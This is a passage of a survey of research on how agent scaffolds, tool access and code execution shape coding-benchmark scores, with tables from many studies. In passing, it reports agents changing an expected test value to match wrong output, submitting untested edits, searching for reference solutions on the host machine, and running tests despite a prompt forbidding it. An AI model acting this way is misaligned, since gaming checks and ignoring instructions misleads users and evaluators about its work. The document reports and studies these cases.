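|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 63.2% | 0.5 | 52.8% | 10.9 |
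| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 72.4% | 0.3 | 64.9% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 77.6% | 3.3 | 76.8% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 74.2% | 2.0 | 74.2% | 2.0 |

The developers' advantage ranges from 0.3 to 10.9 points, depending on the model and the open scaffold used for comparison. The range of 2 to 4 points depends partly on which rows Guo and colleagues chose.

Reasoning settings are a second problem. The 76.8% for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent comes from a run with extended thinking, and the survey notes that the same source gives 74.4% at medium reasoning. This 2.4-point difference within one scaffold is about as large as the effect that the survey attributes to scaffolds. Guo and colleagues warn that snapshots, reasoning settings and retry budgets don't always match, and that developers' scores are not controlled comparisons. They also treat OpenAI's 7-point advantage as hard to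 interpret because the model versions differ. However, they don't apply most of these cautions to their conclusion about Claude and Gemini.

One could defend the attribution by counting everything except the model's weights as part of the scaffold. The attribution would then be true almost by definition, provided the snapshots match, but it would give no reason to single out prompts or candidate selection. The data show that developers' published scores are usually somewhat higher, but not why.

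### Three models in three scaffolds on CORE-Bench

Comparisons are more informative when one team runs several models through several scaffolds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this with CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code, data and README file. Top agents had come close to a perfect score on the hardest version. The team corrected or removed faulty tasks, added new ones to make a set of 39, and examined what a saturated benchmark can still measure, including the separate roles of model and scaffold.

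Each of three models ran in two open-source scaffolds, OpenCode and CORE-Agent, and in its developer's own scaffold (Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4). The brackets give the reasoning setting.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (thinking) | 82.1% (thinking) | 82.1% (none) |
| Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (adaptive) | 82.1% (none) | 100% (none) |
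| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (medium), 97.4% (high) | 84.6% (high) | 51.3% (medium) |

The settings vary, so only some of these cells are fair to compare. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 37 of the 39 tasks in Codex CLI and 20 in CORE-Agent, a gap too large to be chance. Opus 4.6 without reasoning solved all 39 in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode. CORE-Agent is the best of the three scaffolds for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4, so the effect of a scaffold clearly depends on the model.

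A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks in OpenCode and 32 in CORE-Agent, but in each scaffold it solved six tasks that it failed in the other. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, and reasoning was on in one scaffold and off in the other. Nadgir and colleagues add that picking the best of the three scaffolds for each task would give Opus 4.5 a perfect score. But that gives the model three attempts per task and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds, and three attempts in a single scaffold would have raised the score too.

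The logs show that the scaffold changed how a model worked. In one task, the agent had to recover a result about political news sharing from a figure in a paper. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 ran the two scripts behind the figure and calculated the group averages directly, without drawing the plot. In CORE-Agent, the same model generated the plot and had a vision model read it, which picked the wrong group. Opus 4.6 noticed the error by checking against its own Python version of the analysis and confirmed the right answer in R. Both runs passed. In OpenCode, Opus 4.6 tried to compile a software package that the task didn't need and ran out of time.

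Opus 4.6 read its answer from a figure in 3% of cases in Claude Code and 31% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 did so in 1% of cases in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. Answers read from a figure were right 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code or given up. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these fallbacks. Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in CORE-Agent while often reading answers from figures, so doing this probably lowers accuracy mainly when a model resorts to it after something else has failed. The team concludes that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated.

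### The case for disclosing the scaffold

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has a public leaderboard on which many models appear in several scaffolds. Guo and colleagues found that, for the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, a model's best and worst scores were typically 13.6 points apart. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine entries for Opus 4.6, from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in an agent called ForgeCode. Claude Code ranks last here, although it looked like the stronger scaffold in the SWE-bench Pro example.

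These spreads are also observational, and they tend to widen as more teams submit entries. The choice of model also matters a great deal on the same leaderboard. With the Terminus 2 scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 35.2% and its GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%.

Gorinova and colleagues argue that a score reported as "Model M, 65%" describes a whole system of model, scaffold and environment, so comparing it with another model's score compares two systems. They want leaderboards to require each submission to state its model, scaffold version, environment and dataset version. They also want each entry to include at least one test that changes something other than the model and compares the result with a fixed baseline.

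Zhang and colleagues reach a similar position by a different argument. People read the same number as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress, or a property of the deployed agent. Only the third reading is well defined, because the scaffold helped to produce the score. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold's budgets, tools, context handling, retry rules, logging, checks and permissions. A card would have exposed the problem with the 55.4% figure immediately. But a card doesn't measure how many points a difference between scaffolds is worth, so comparisons between models also need one of two designs.

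The first design, a locked scaffold, runs every model in the same scaffold, H\*. It ranks the models by B(M, H\*), where B(M, H) is the score of model M in scaffold H. The ranking is valid for H\* and may not hold in other scaffolds.

The second design is a full grid, in which every model runs in every scaffold. The variance of the scores in a grid then splits exactly into three parts:

variance of B = variance of the models' averages + variance of the scaffolds' averages + interaction

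Here a model's average is taken over scaffolds, and a scaffold's average over models. In Zhang and colleagues' own grid of three models and three scaffolds, the total variation in scores is about 19 squared percentage points. Differences between the scaffolds' averages account for 16.7 of this, differences between the models' averages for 0.6, and the interaction between model and scaffold for 1.8. Some of the interaction will be noise, since each cell averages only two runs.

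This split depends heavily on which models and scaffolds are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard. Adding one weak model would raise the models' share, and dropping the minimal scaffold would lower the scaffolds' share. They don't claim their ratio is universal, and they limit their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable ability. A grid is also expensive, because testing 25 models in three scaffolds takes 75 full runs instead of 25.

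### Which scaffold to lock, and for whom

A locked scaffold is the same for every model but may suit some models better than others. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT models consistently score higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus-2, by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5. Opus 4.5 scored about as well in Terminus-2 as in Anthropic's report. Locking Terminus-2 would therefore put GPT-5 at a severe disadvantage and have little effect on Opus 4.5. Gorinova and colleagues point out that developers may train a model on particular conventions for using tools, which match some scaffolds better than others.

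On CORE-Bench, the winning model depends on which scaffold is used. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 49 points. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 leads by a single task, though with a higher reasoning setting. Even a minimal scaffold is not neutral, because it favours models that need little support. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, says that using one system prompt for all models on a SWE-bench leaderboard is important for fairness but leaves the quality of different scaffolds unmeasured.

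Another option is to let each model use its best scaffold. Cognition did this for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 by reporting the best result from three scaffolds, but took other models' scores from their developers. The best of three noisy results is too high on average, and this benefits only the models tested on three scaffolds.

Augment Code's runs of Auggie, Cursor and Claude Code are more relevant to people who buy coding agents as whole products than results from a locked scaffold that nobody sells. However, only 2 points separate the three products' scores.

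Gorinova and colleagues propose an extra test, and a leaderboard that uses the same baseline scaffold for it across all models can serve both buyers and researchers who rank models. Each model would then have one score in its own product and one in the shared scaffold, which takes two runs per model instead of one for every combination of model and scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation could support something like this, since the research group added Claude Code and Codex as scaffolds in February 2026.

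## The same model tested by single call and as an agent

Leaderboards seldom show the same model under both API-only access and an agent scaffold. A matched test runs the model both ways on the same tasks, so differences between models can't explain the score gap. The gap may instead arise because the single call lacked information (the right files), feedback (the results of running the code) or a usable answer format. Any one of these can produce a gap on its own.

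### Early tests, 2024 and 2025

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave one model the same kind of bug-fixing task in three ways: with retrieved files in the prompt, with a plain command-line shell, and with commands designed to help a language model find, edit and run files. Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) note in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* that the model did substantially better with the designed commands than with plain tool access. Moving from the plain shell to the designed commands changed only the scaffold, whereas moving from retrieved files to a shell added information and feedback and changed the output format.

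Two later papers removed parts of the agent. Agentless (2024) keeps the repeated calls but fixes their order in advance. *Putting It All into Context* (2025) gives the model no tools but puts the repository into the prompt. That prompt should close most of the gap if a single call mainly lacks information, and leave most of it if the call mainly lacks feedback. The models and scores in these three papers are long out of date, but newer studies still use similar designs.

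### Six models on finite element tasks

The most complete matched test so far comes from engineering. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked models to write 17 Python functions for the finite element method, which calculates how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving their equations together. The prompt gives the function's name and arguments, a detailed description of the physics and the numerical method, and in some tasks a set of helper functions. An answer passes only if its results match those of a reference solution on every fixed test input.

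Six models did all 17 tasks in three conditions:

- A single call, with no chance to run anything.
- SimpleAgent, a minimal scaffold that the team wrote for the study. The model can run Python code in a fresh sandbox or submit its answer. It can submit only if it has run some code and the latest run ended without an error.
- OpenHands, a general-purpose open-source scaffold, with a command line, file editing, a web browser, planning tools and sub-agents.

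This comparison is cleaner than most bug-fixing tests allow. The task description is complete, so the single call isn't missing any files, and it returns a function instead of a patch with line numbers. Compared with SimpleAgent, it mainly lacks feedback and the chance to write further drafts.

Each model made five attempts at each task, or 85 runs per condition. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

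| Model | Single call | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

Every model scored higher in SimpleAgent than with a single call, with an average gain of 10.6 points. About half of that gain came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which doubled its score. The other five models gained 6.1 points on average, and GLM-5.2's gain was two runs out of 85. In OpenHands the average gain was only 4.1 points, with no gain for GLM-5.2 and a loss of more than 9 points for Kimi K3.

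DeepSeek V4 Flash had the most room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain its gain. GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2 also failed more than 40% of their single calls, and running code helped them very little.

### Tasks that got worse

The averages combine gains and losses. Across the 102 pairs of model and task (six models, 17 tasks), the number of successes out of five was higher in SimpleAgent than by single call for 41 pairs, lower for 12 and the same for 49. In ten of the 41, the model had never solved the task by single call. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, went from no successes to five on the task about the vibration of an elastic bar. In OpenHands, the number was higher for 31 pairs and lower for 18.

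With only five runs per count, some of these changes are ordinary variation. If all of them were, rises and falls would be about equally common. They clearly are not for SimpleAgent, but the evidence of more than ordinary variation is much weaker for OpenHands.

Some of the losses happened because the agent never submitted anything. Each agent run was limited to 2 million tokens, 200 steps and two hours. Nine of the 510 SimpleAgent runs ended at the token or time limit, compared with 83 of the 510 OpenHands runs. Kimi K3 solved one of the tasks in all five single calls but used up its tokens in all five OpenHands runs, so the token limit stopped some runs that could have succeeded.

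Limits don't explain every loss, though. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded five times on a three-dimensional vibration task with single calls but never in OpenHands, although it submitted code every time.

Scoring an unfinished run as zero is fair, because a user whose agent runs out of tokens has no answer. Excluding unfinished runs reverses the order of the two scaffolds. Among runs that submitted an answer, about 76% passed in OpenHands and 71% in SimpleAgent. But whether a run finishes depends partly on the scaffold, so excluding unfinished runs has the same flaw as counting only valid patches.

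### Unequal conditions in the finite element study

The three conditions differed in some ways that have little to do with being an agent. The model could write at least 128,000 tokens in the single call, but at most 30,000 per call in the agent conditions. If this difference affected the scores, it favoured the single call, and the gains in the table are slightly too low.

Only OpenHands had internet access. Agents opened the browser in 30 of the 510 runs, and some downloaded files from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark. In preliminary runs, agents had also tried to find the reference solutions on the same machine, so the team isolated OpenHands in a container. Despite the extra information and tools, five of the six models did worse in OpenHands than in SimpleAgent. The scaffolds also differ in their prompts and submission rules, and Hamdi and colleagues say that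 their comparison can't isolate the effect of any single design choice.

Whether agent access helped also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass@3, which requires at least one of three attempts to succeed, rose from 70.6% by single call to 80.6% in SimpleAgent, but its pass^3, which requires all three to succeed, went from 38.8% to 38.2%. Running code let the model solve more tasks at least once without making it more reliable. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, both measures rose sharply, with pass^3 going from 14.1% to 53.5%.

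### Agents that relied on weak tests

Part of the reason running the code didn't help more is that feedback is only useful if it reveals the mistake. The finite element tasks come with no tests for the agent to run, so it has to write its own. In 249 runs across the two scaffolds, it submitted code that then failed the benchmark's checks.

Hamdi and colleagues sorted these failures into six overlapping categories:

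- In 73.1% of the failed runs, the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape.
- In 70.3%, the agent relied on general checks that wrong code can also pass, such as whether a matrix is symmetric.
- In 28.5%, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code. Kimi K3 misread the same material parameter in both.
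- In 12.0%, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its own wrong output.
- In 6.0%, the agent edited the code after its last test and submitted the untested version.
- In 4.4%, the test was too lenient to catch anything. One of GPT-5.6 Luna's tests had such a wide tolerance that an answer of zero would have passed.

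Three language models assigned the categories, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where their labels differed, so the percentages are approximate. A bigger limitation is that the analysis covers only failed runs. Successful runs may contain equally weak tests, in which case weak tests would not explain failure well. The individual cases are still convincing because they show how a wrong answer passed the agent's checks.

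SimpleAgent made 14 of the 15 submissions of untested edits, partly because its submission rule checks that the latest run ended without an error, but not that the model is submitting the code from that run. A better rule would probably have saved a few of these runs, so even this simple scaffold's score partly reflects a small design decision.

The team then tried a version of SimpleAgent in which one agent wrote the code and another wrote tests from the task description, without access to the source code. The testing agent also decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 92.9% of runs succeeded, compared with 88.2% when the roles were reversed. In single calls, Astra had scored 82.4% and Fable 87.1%.

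These are the best results in the study, but they don't show that the separate tester was responsible. Neither model ran alone in SimpleAgent, so some of the gain could come from being able to run code. Fable's single-call score is also higher than any score the other six models got in either scaffold.

### When the prompt already contains the right file

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) reports a test in which the single call did better than the agent. The researchers removed one method at a time from Django, a Python web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and asked models to rewrite the missing method. They used Django's own tests to check whether the new version worked.

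For the single call, the prompt contained the method's name and arguments, a description of what it does, and the whole source file with that method missing. As an agent in the SWE-agent scaffold, the model started with only the description and the path to the file, and had to open the file itself.

One of the models was SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that its developers had trained on records of agent runs. The results were:

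| Condition | Methods solved |
|---|---|
| Single call | 66.6% |
| Agent, at most 10 steps | 39.6% |
| Agent, at most 75 steps | 63.5% |

The jump at 75 steps suggests that the agent often ran out of steps when limited to ten. Even with 75, it scored below the single call by 11 of the 359 methods. The model had only one attempt at each method, so it's best to treat the two scores as roughly equal. The original Qwen model, without the agent training, fell from 64.1% by single call to 8.6% as an agent with ten steps.

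An agent had little to do in this test. The median method is four lines long, the description explains its purpose, and the surrounding code is in the prompt. Fixing a reported bug is different, because the programmer first has to find the faulty code. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that some tasks are better solved without a scaffold. That seems right, but their test can't show how common such tasks are.

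### Verilog and the problem of matching tasks

Yubeaton and colleagues built an agent to write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The agent could read and edit files, compile its design and simulate it. They found that it often did worse than a model without tools.

Comparing single-call and agent scores fairly requires the same problems as well as the same model. The benchmark the team used has one set of problems meant for single responses and another meant for agents. On the agent set, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 36.7% of the problems without tools and 43.5% as an agent, a gain of about 7 points. It solved 50.7% of the single-response set without tools, so comparing that score with the 43.5% would wrongly suggest that working as an agent lowered its performance by about 7 points.

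Here are the results for all seven models on the same set of problems:

| Model | Without tools | As an agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 42.0% | 45.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1% | 21.7% |

Two models gained several points, two lost several, and three hardly changed.

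The paper describes the condition without tools in one place as a single pass with all the files in the prompt, and in another as the team's agent with its tools switched off. Yubeaton and colleagues suggest that the scaffolding, not the tools, causes the losses. But if both conditions used the scaffold, it can't explain a difference between them. If the condition without tools was a single pass, the losses could come from the scaffold, the tools or both.

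In either case, the agent's task was harder in two ways. It received only the initial prompt and had to find the other files. It also had to edit the design file with shell commands and then signal that it had finished, rather than submit its answer as text. The agent therefore had the more awkward output format here, whereas on SWE-bench the single call usually does.

Crashes caused many of the agent failures. Kimi K2.5 crashed in 39.1% of its agent runs. In one Gemini 3.1 Pro run, the model wrote a reasonable design, fixed a compilation error and started a simulation, which printed so much output that the next call exceeded the model's limit of about a million tokens. The run failed because the scaffold passed on all the output. The same model might have succeeded with a scaffold that truncated it.

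The team also rewrote the system prompt so that the agent had to read every file, then plan, make and verify its edits before finishing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's crash rate fell from 9.1% to 1.7%, and its score rose to 47.6%, about the same as without tools. Kimi K2.5 improved to 25.0% but remained 9 points below its score without tools. So the agent's lower score came partly from its instructions, at least for Gemini.

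### Answers that the evaluation software can't read

Format problems can lower the API-only score a great deal, because in a single call nobody tells the model that something went wrong.

*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) tests whether models can find security flaws in programs written in Rust. Of its 173 programs, 95 contain a known vulnerability and 78 contain the corrected code. To isolate the contribution of the agent set-up, the team ran four models both as agents with a shell and through a single API call. The call included the whole codebase, so the model had all the code that the agent could read. Both conditions required an answer in JSON.

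The table shows how many answers the software couldn't read, and how often the model named at least one function that really was vulnerable.

| Model | Unreadable, API | Unreadable, agent | Found a vulnerable function, API | Found a vulnerable function, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.2% | 0.6% | 38.9% | 46.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | 5.8% | 0.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8% | 11.6% | 31.6% | 52.6% |
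| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1.7% | 9.8% | 38.9% | 44.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has by far the largest gap, at 21 points, and also the most unreadable answers. The requested JSON puts an explanation before the findings, and Gemini's explanations were so long that most answers hit the output limit before reaching the findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used up its tokens on a long introduction before the JSON.

Gemini gave 107 unreadable answers. At least 29 of them concerned vulnerable programs, because there were only 78 corrected programs. The agent's lead is only 20 programs, so format failures could account for the whole gap, though it is unknown how many of the unreadable answers were right. Raising the output limit or asking for a shorter explanation would have been an easy way to find out.

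Format problems can't explain Qwen's result, because Qwen had more trouble as an agent. It reached the 100-message limit in 16 runs but still found a vulnerable function in five more programs than it did through the API. Gemini's agent also had format problems, and in 20 runs it gave its answer in the conversation instead of writing it to the required file.

GPT 5.4 did slightly better by API, with 48 programs against 44 with the shell. Each condition had only one run, so a difference of four programs could easily disappear in a rerun. The result therefore doesn't establish that the shell made GPT 5.4 worse, and there is no sign that it helped. The software couldn't read ten of the API answers, so a better format might have widened the API's small lead.

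A model's training can cause the same problem. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a smaller model trained on records of agent runs, solved only 5.9% of the Django methods by single call, while the model it was built from solved 52.9%. Shibaev and colleagues found that for 113 methods the original model had written correctly, the tests never ran on the trained model's answer, typically because it wrapped its code in the kind of tags it had learned from its agent training. The 32B version mostly kept to the requested format.

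With ten steps in SWE-agent, the trained 7B model scored 24.5%, so the scaffold appears to add almost 19 points. The original 7B model scored zero in the same scaffold, which appears to lower its score by 53 points. Both differences are weak evidence about the value of tools, because each model did badly in the condition whose format it hadn't learned. Testing only one of the models would have led to a confident and misleading conclusion.

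### Office documents and a bundle of changes

The largest gains for leading models come from a study of office work. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 practical tasks from a Chinese national computer exam in which candidates edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. A typical task requires dozens of specific changes, such as a font, a chart style or a slide animation. Software checks 7,118 of these details across the tasks, and each model's score is the share of available points it earned.

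| Model | Single call | As an agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.2% | 68.8% (Codex) | 32.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.6% | 53.0% (Claude Code) | 16.4 points |

In the single call, the model wrote one Python program that had to make all the edits. It received prepared instructions, screenshots of the documents, and a prompt to use three specified Python libraries. The agents received only the exam paper and the files, but they could run and correct their programs for up to an hour and use any available tools, including Microsoft Office.

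Lv and colleagues decline to say which of these differences caused the gains. They describe the result as a comparison of two systems, not as proof that repeated debugging works, and leave the separate effects of feedback, tools and scaffolding to future research. This is the right reading, because the systems differ in several ways at once, but the data contain some hints about the separate effects.

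With a single call, only 56.8% of GPT-5.5's programs and 61.5% of Opus 4.7's ran without an error, compared with 98% or more in the agent runs. Some of the gain probably comes from a little feedback, of the kind a person would normally give a chatbot by pasting back the error message and asking for a correction.

Crashes probably do not explain the whole score difference. The team estimates that Opus 4.7's single-call programs earned roughly 60% of the points when they ran. If Claude Code's only effect were to repair crashes, and the crashed tasks were no harder than the rest, it should also have scored about 60%, but it scored 53.0%. The crashed tasks may well have been harder, or the agent may have done worse without the prepared instructions and screenshots.

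The choice of tools probably mattered too. Codex gained the most in PowerPoint, almost 44 points over the single call. PowerPoint tasks often involve animations, which the prescribed library supports poorly but Microsoft Office exposes directly. A single call allowed to write code for Office might have done better even without feedback.

Codex scored lower than the single call on 23 of the 200 tasks, sometimes because it kept editing a good document and made it worse. Gains on most tasks far outweighed these losses, but a user who already has a correct document risks ending up with a worse one by letting the agent continue.

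### Comparing what the single calls lacked

The table compares the five studies by what the single call lacked. The last column gives the agent's score minus the single call's score, in percentage points.

| Study | Information | Feedback | Answer format | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamdi and colleagues, SimpleAgent | Same as the agent | None | A Python function | 2 to 33 |
| Hamdi and colleagues, OpenHands | No internet | None | A Python function | −9 to 14 |
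| Shibaev and colleagues, 32B trained model | More than the agent at the start | None | A Python method | −27 with 10 steps, −3 with 75 |
| Yubeaton and colleagues | More than the agent at the start | None | Easier than the agent's | −12 to 7 |
| *RUSTMIZAN* | The whole codebase | None | JSON, often cut off for two models | −4 to 21 |
| Lv and colleagues | Prepared instructions and screenshots | None | A program limited to three libraries | 16 and 33 |

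The single call had no feedback in any of these studies, but the gap ranged from −27 to 33 points, so feedback alone doesn't determine its size. The agents fell behind most often in the two studies where they had to look for material that the single call received at the start. The gaps were largest where the single call had another handicap, such as a cut-off answer or a poor library, or where the model was weak, like DeepSeek V4 Flash.

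That pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and scoring. To measure how much running code helps, an evaluator has to remove only that ability from the agent. It would also help to compare one agent run with several single calls that together cost the same.

None of the five studies used the ordinary bug-fixing task from SWE-bench, where a single call usually lacks enough information, feedback and a convenient output format. A large gap between single-call and agent scores is therefore expected on that task, and most of it might disappear if the evaluator supplied the right files and accepted edited code instead of a patch.

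## Experiments that change one part of an agent

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed only bug-fixing agents' ability to run code, and the resolve rate hardly changed. Other teams have varied the tools, the planning step or the handling of context. These experiments come closer to isolating single causes than a comparison of API-only access with a whole agent does, but the effects of the parts may not add up to the whole gap.

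### Bug fixing without running code

Lin and colleagues used 200 tasks: the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original benchmark. Three agents attempted them. Two were commercial products, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning effort. The third was the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent attempted each task once at five levels of access to code execution, which makes 3,000 runs:

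- Prohibited: the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the environment lacked the project's dependencies.
- One test run: the prompt gave the agent a budget of one point. A test run cost 1 point and a script 0.3.
- Three test runs: the same, with three points.
- Cost-aware: the agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to keep the cost in mind.
- Unrestricted.

At every level, the agent could still search, read and edit files over many steps. This is the design's advantage over a comparison with Agentless, which removes both the agent's loop and its repeated execution.

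The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

| Agent | Tasks | Prohibited | One test run | Three test runs | Cost-aware | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
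| OpenCode | Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, unrestricted execution raised the score by 1.25 points on average. Out of 400 pairs of runs, 21 succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it. If the pairs are independent, a 95% interval for the effect is about −2 to +4 points. The data therefore rule out a large benefit on these tasks, but not a benefit of 3 or 4 points. Lin and colleagues also formally tested whether the two conditions were equivalent to within 5 points. Only one of the six rows passed, which they attribute to the small number of tasks per row.

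The savings in tokens and time were much clearer. Without execution, Claude Code used 56 to 62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time. Codex used at most 14% fewer tokens, because test output made up a small part of its already long runs.

Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and the missing dependencies stopped only about a quarter of these attempts. It completed 0.55 to 0.59 test runs per task, compared with about seven when unrestricted. This count covers only test frameworks such as pytest. It excludes any scripts that the agent wrote and ran itself, which the ban was also meant to prevent.

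Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the 100 Verified tasks with Claude Code and blocked the test commands in the agent's settings. It resolved 63 tasks, against 67 with unrestricted execution, so the test runs that broke the original ban evidently hadn't hidden a big effect. They also compared results on only the tasks where the agent had never tried to run a test under the original ban, and found a gap of 4.8 points for Claude Code on Verified. That comparison is weaker, because an agent may be more likely to break the ban on tasks where it is struggling.

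### Patches that passed the agent's own tests

Running code did not help agents much here, whether they did it before an edit, to reproduce the bug and find the faulty code, or after an edit, to check the patch.

The commercial agents were good at finding the right file even without execution. On tasks they resolved in both conditions, they edited at least one correct file more than 95% of the time, with or without execution. Claude Code reproduced the bug first in 55% of these tasks, but only about half of its reproduction runs produced anything useful for finding the fault, such as a stack trace. Between 54 and 66% of the commercial agents' runs contained a single edit, so many patches needed no revision.

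The agents' checks after editing often missed the mistake. Among the failed tasks where Claude Code had tested its patch, 81% included at least one run in which its tests passed, and for Codex the share was 100%. The paper counts 84 failed tasks for Claude Code in one place and 58 in another, so its exact share is uncertain. The agent chooses or writes its tests according to its own reading of the issue. If it has misread the issue, the patch and the tests will probably be wrong in the same way, as Hamdi and colleagues found with finite element code, and a passing test then gives the agent a reason to stop.

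These percentages overstate the problem a little, because one passing run at any point was enough to count and a project's existing tests mostly pass anyway. OpenAI found faulty tasks in Verified, so some of the failed patches may have been correct, and the benchmark may account for part of the missing benefit.

Lin and colleagues sorted the Verified tasks by how many separate blocks of code the maintainers' fix changed. On the 87 tasks with up to three blocks, Claude Code resolved 64 with unrestricted execution and 58 without it. On the 13 tasks with four or more, it resolved three with execution and six without. The team suggests that test output can distract a model from a fix that requires an overview of the code. They may be right, but the results in this second group differ by only three tasks.

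### Whether the models remembered the fixes

Leading models can reproduce some SWE-bench fixes from memory. If the models in this experiment had memorized the fixes for many of the 200 tasks, the small effect of execution would be weak evidence of how much execution helps with new bugs.

One of Lin and colleagues' two replies is that only 24% of Claude Code's patches and 1% of Codex's were identical with and without execution. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely for most tasks. But a model could have memorized which function was faulty and roughly how the maintainers fixed it, and still write different code each time.

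They also reply with the OpenCode result, in which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B resolved 10% of the 200 tasks both with unrestricted execution and with none. The model's training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. They argue that memory doesn't explain the zero effect if it also appears in a model that can't have seen the benchmark.

This reply is weak because a model with a training cutoff before Verified's release in 2024 could still have been trained on the fixes. Verified's tasks were selected from the 2023 benchmark, and the fixes were on GitHub before that.

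The model was also too weak to make much use of test results. It failed 172 of the 200 tasks in both conditions. With unrestricted execution, it tested a patch in about half of those tasks, and a test passed in only ten. Because the model rarely got near a working patch, the experiment doesn't show whether execution would help a stronger model finish one.

Access to execution seemed to matter for this model at one intermediate level. With a budget of one test run, it resolved 31 of the 200 tasks, compared with 20 both under the ban and without restrictions. Lin and colleagues say that unlimited test output filled the model's context window of about 65,000 tokens, so it often submitted no patch. Their own counts make this explanation doubtful, because the model ignored the budget and completed at least ten test runs per task, about as many as without restrictions or more. The prompt's wording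 may have mattered more than the amount of execution.

It is still unclear whether the results depend on the models remembering fixes from their training. Repeating the experiment on bugs that maintainers fixed after the models were trained would test this directly.

A later test suggests that execution matters more for other kinds of work. *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026) tests a scaffold called HERMES, using GPT-5.6 Sol, by removing one mechanism at a time. Without execution feedback, HERMES's SWE-bench score fell from 97.0% to 93.8%, a loss similar to Claude Code's 3 or 4 points on Verified. This roughly doubled its failure rate, from 3.0% to 6.2%. The losses in score were larger on refactoring (9.5 points), command-line tasks (8.2) and building and running software systems (7.2).

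### The same abilities through different tools

In a 2024 test by the SWE-agent team, commands designed for the agent raised its score by 10.7 points over a plain shell. In two newer experiments, such tools had almost no effect on success, although they still changed cost and reliability.

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, compared six sets of tools that gave the model nearly the same abilities. The baseline was a plain command line. The alternatives were:

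- simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing and creating text, alongside the command line;
- a search tool that accepts questions in ordinary language;
- Python as the only tool;
- a scratchpad for notes;
- a list for keeping track of hypotheses about the bug.

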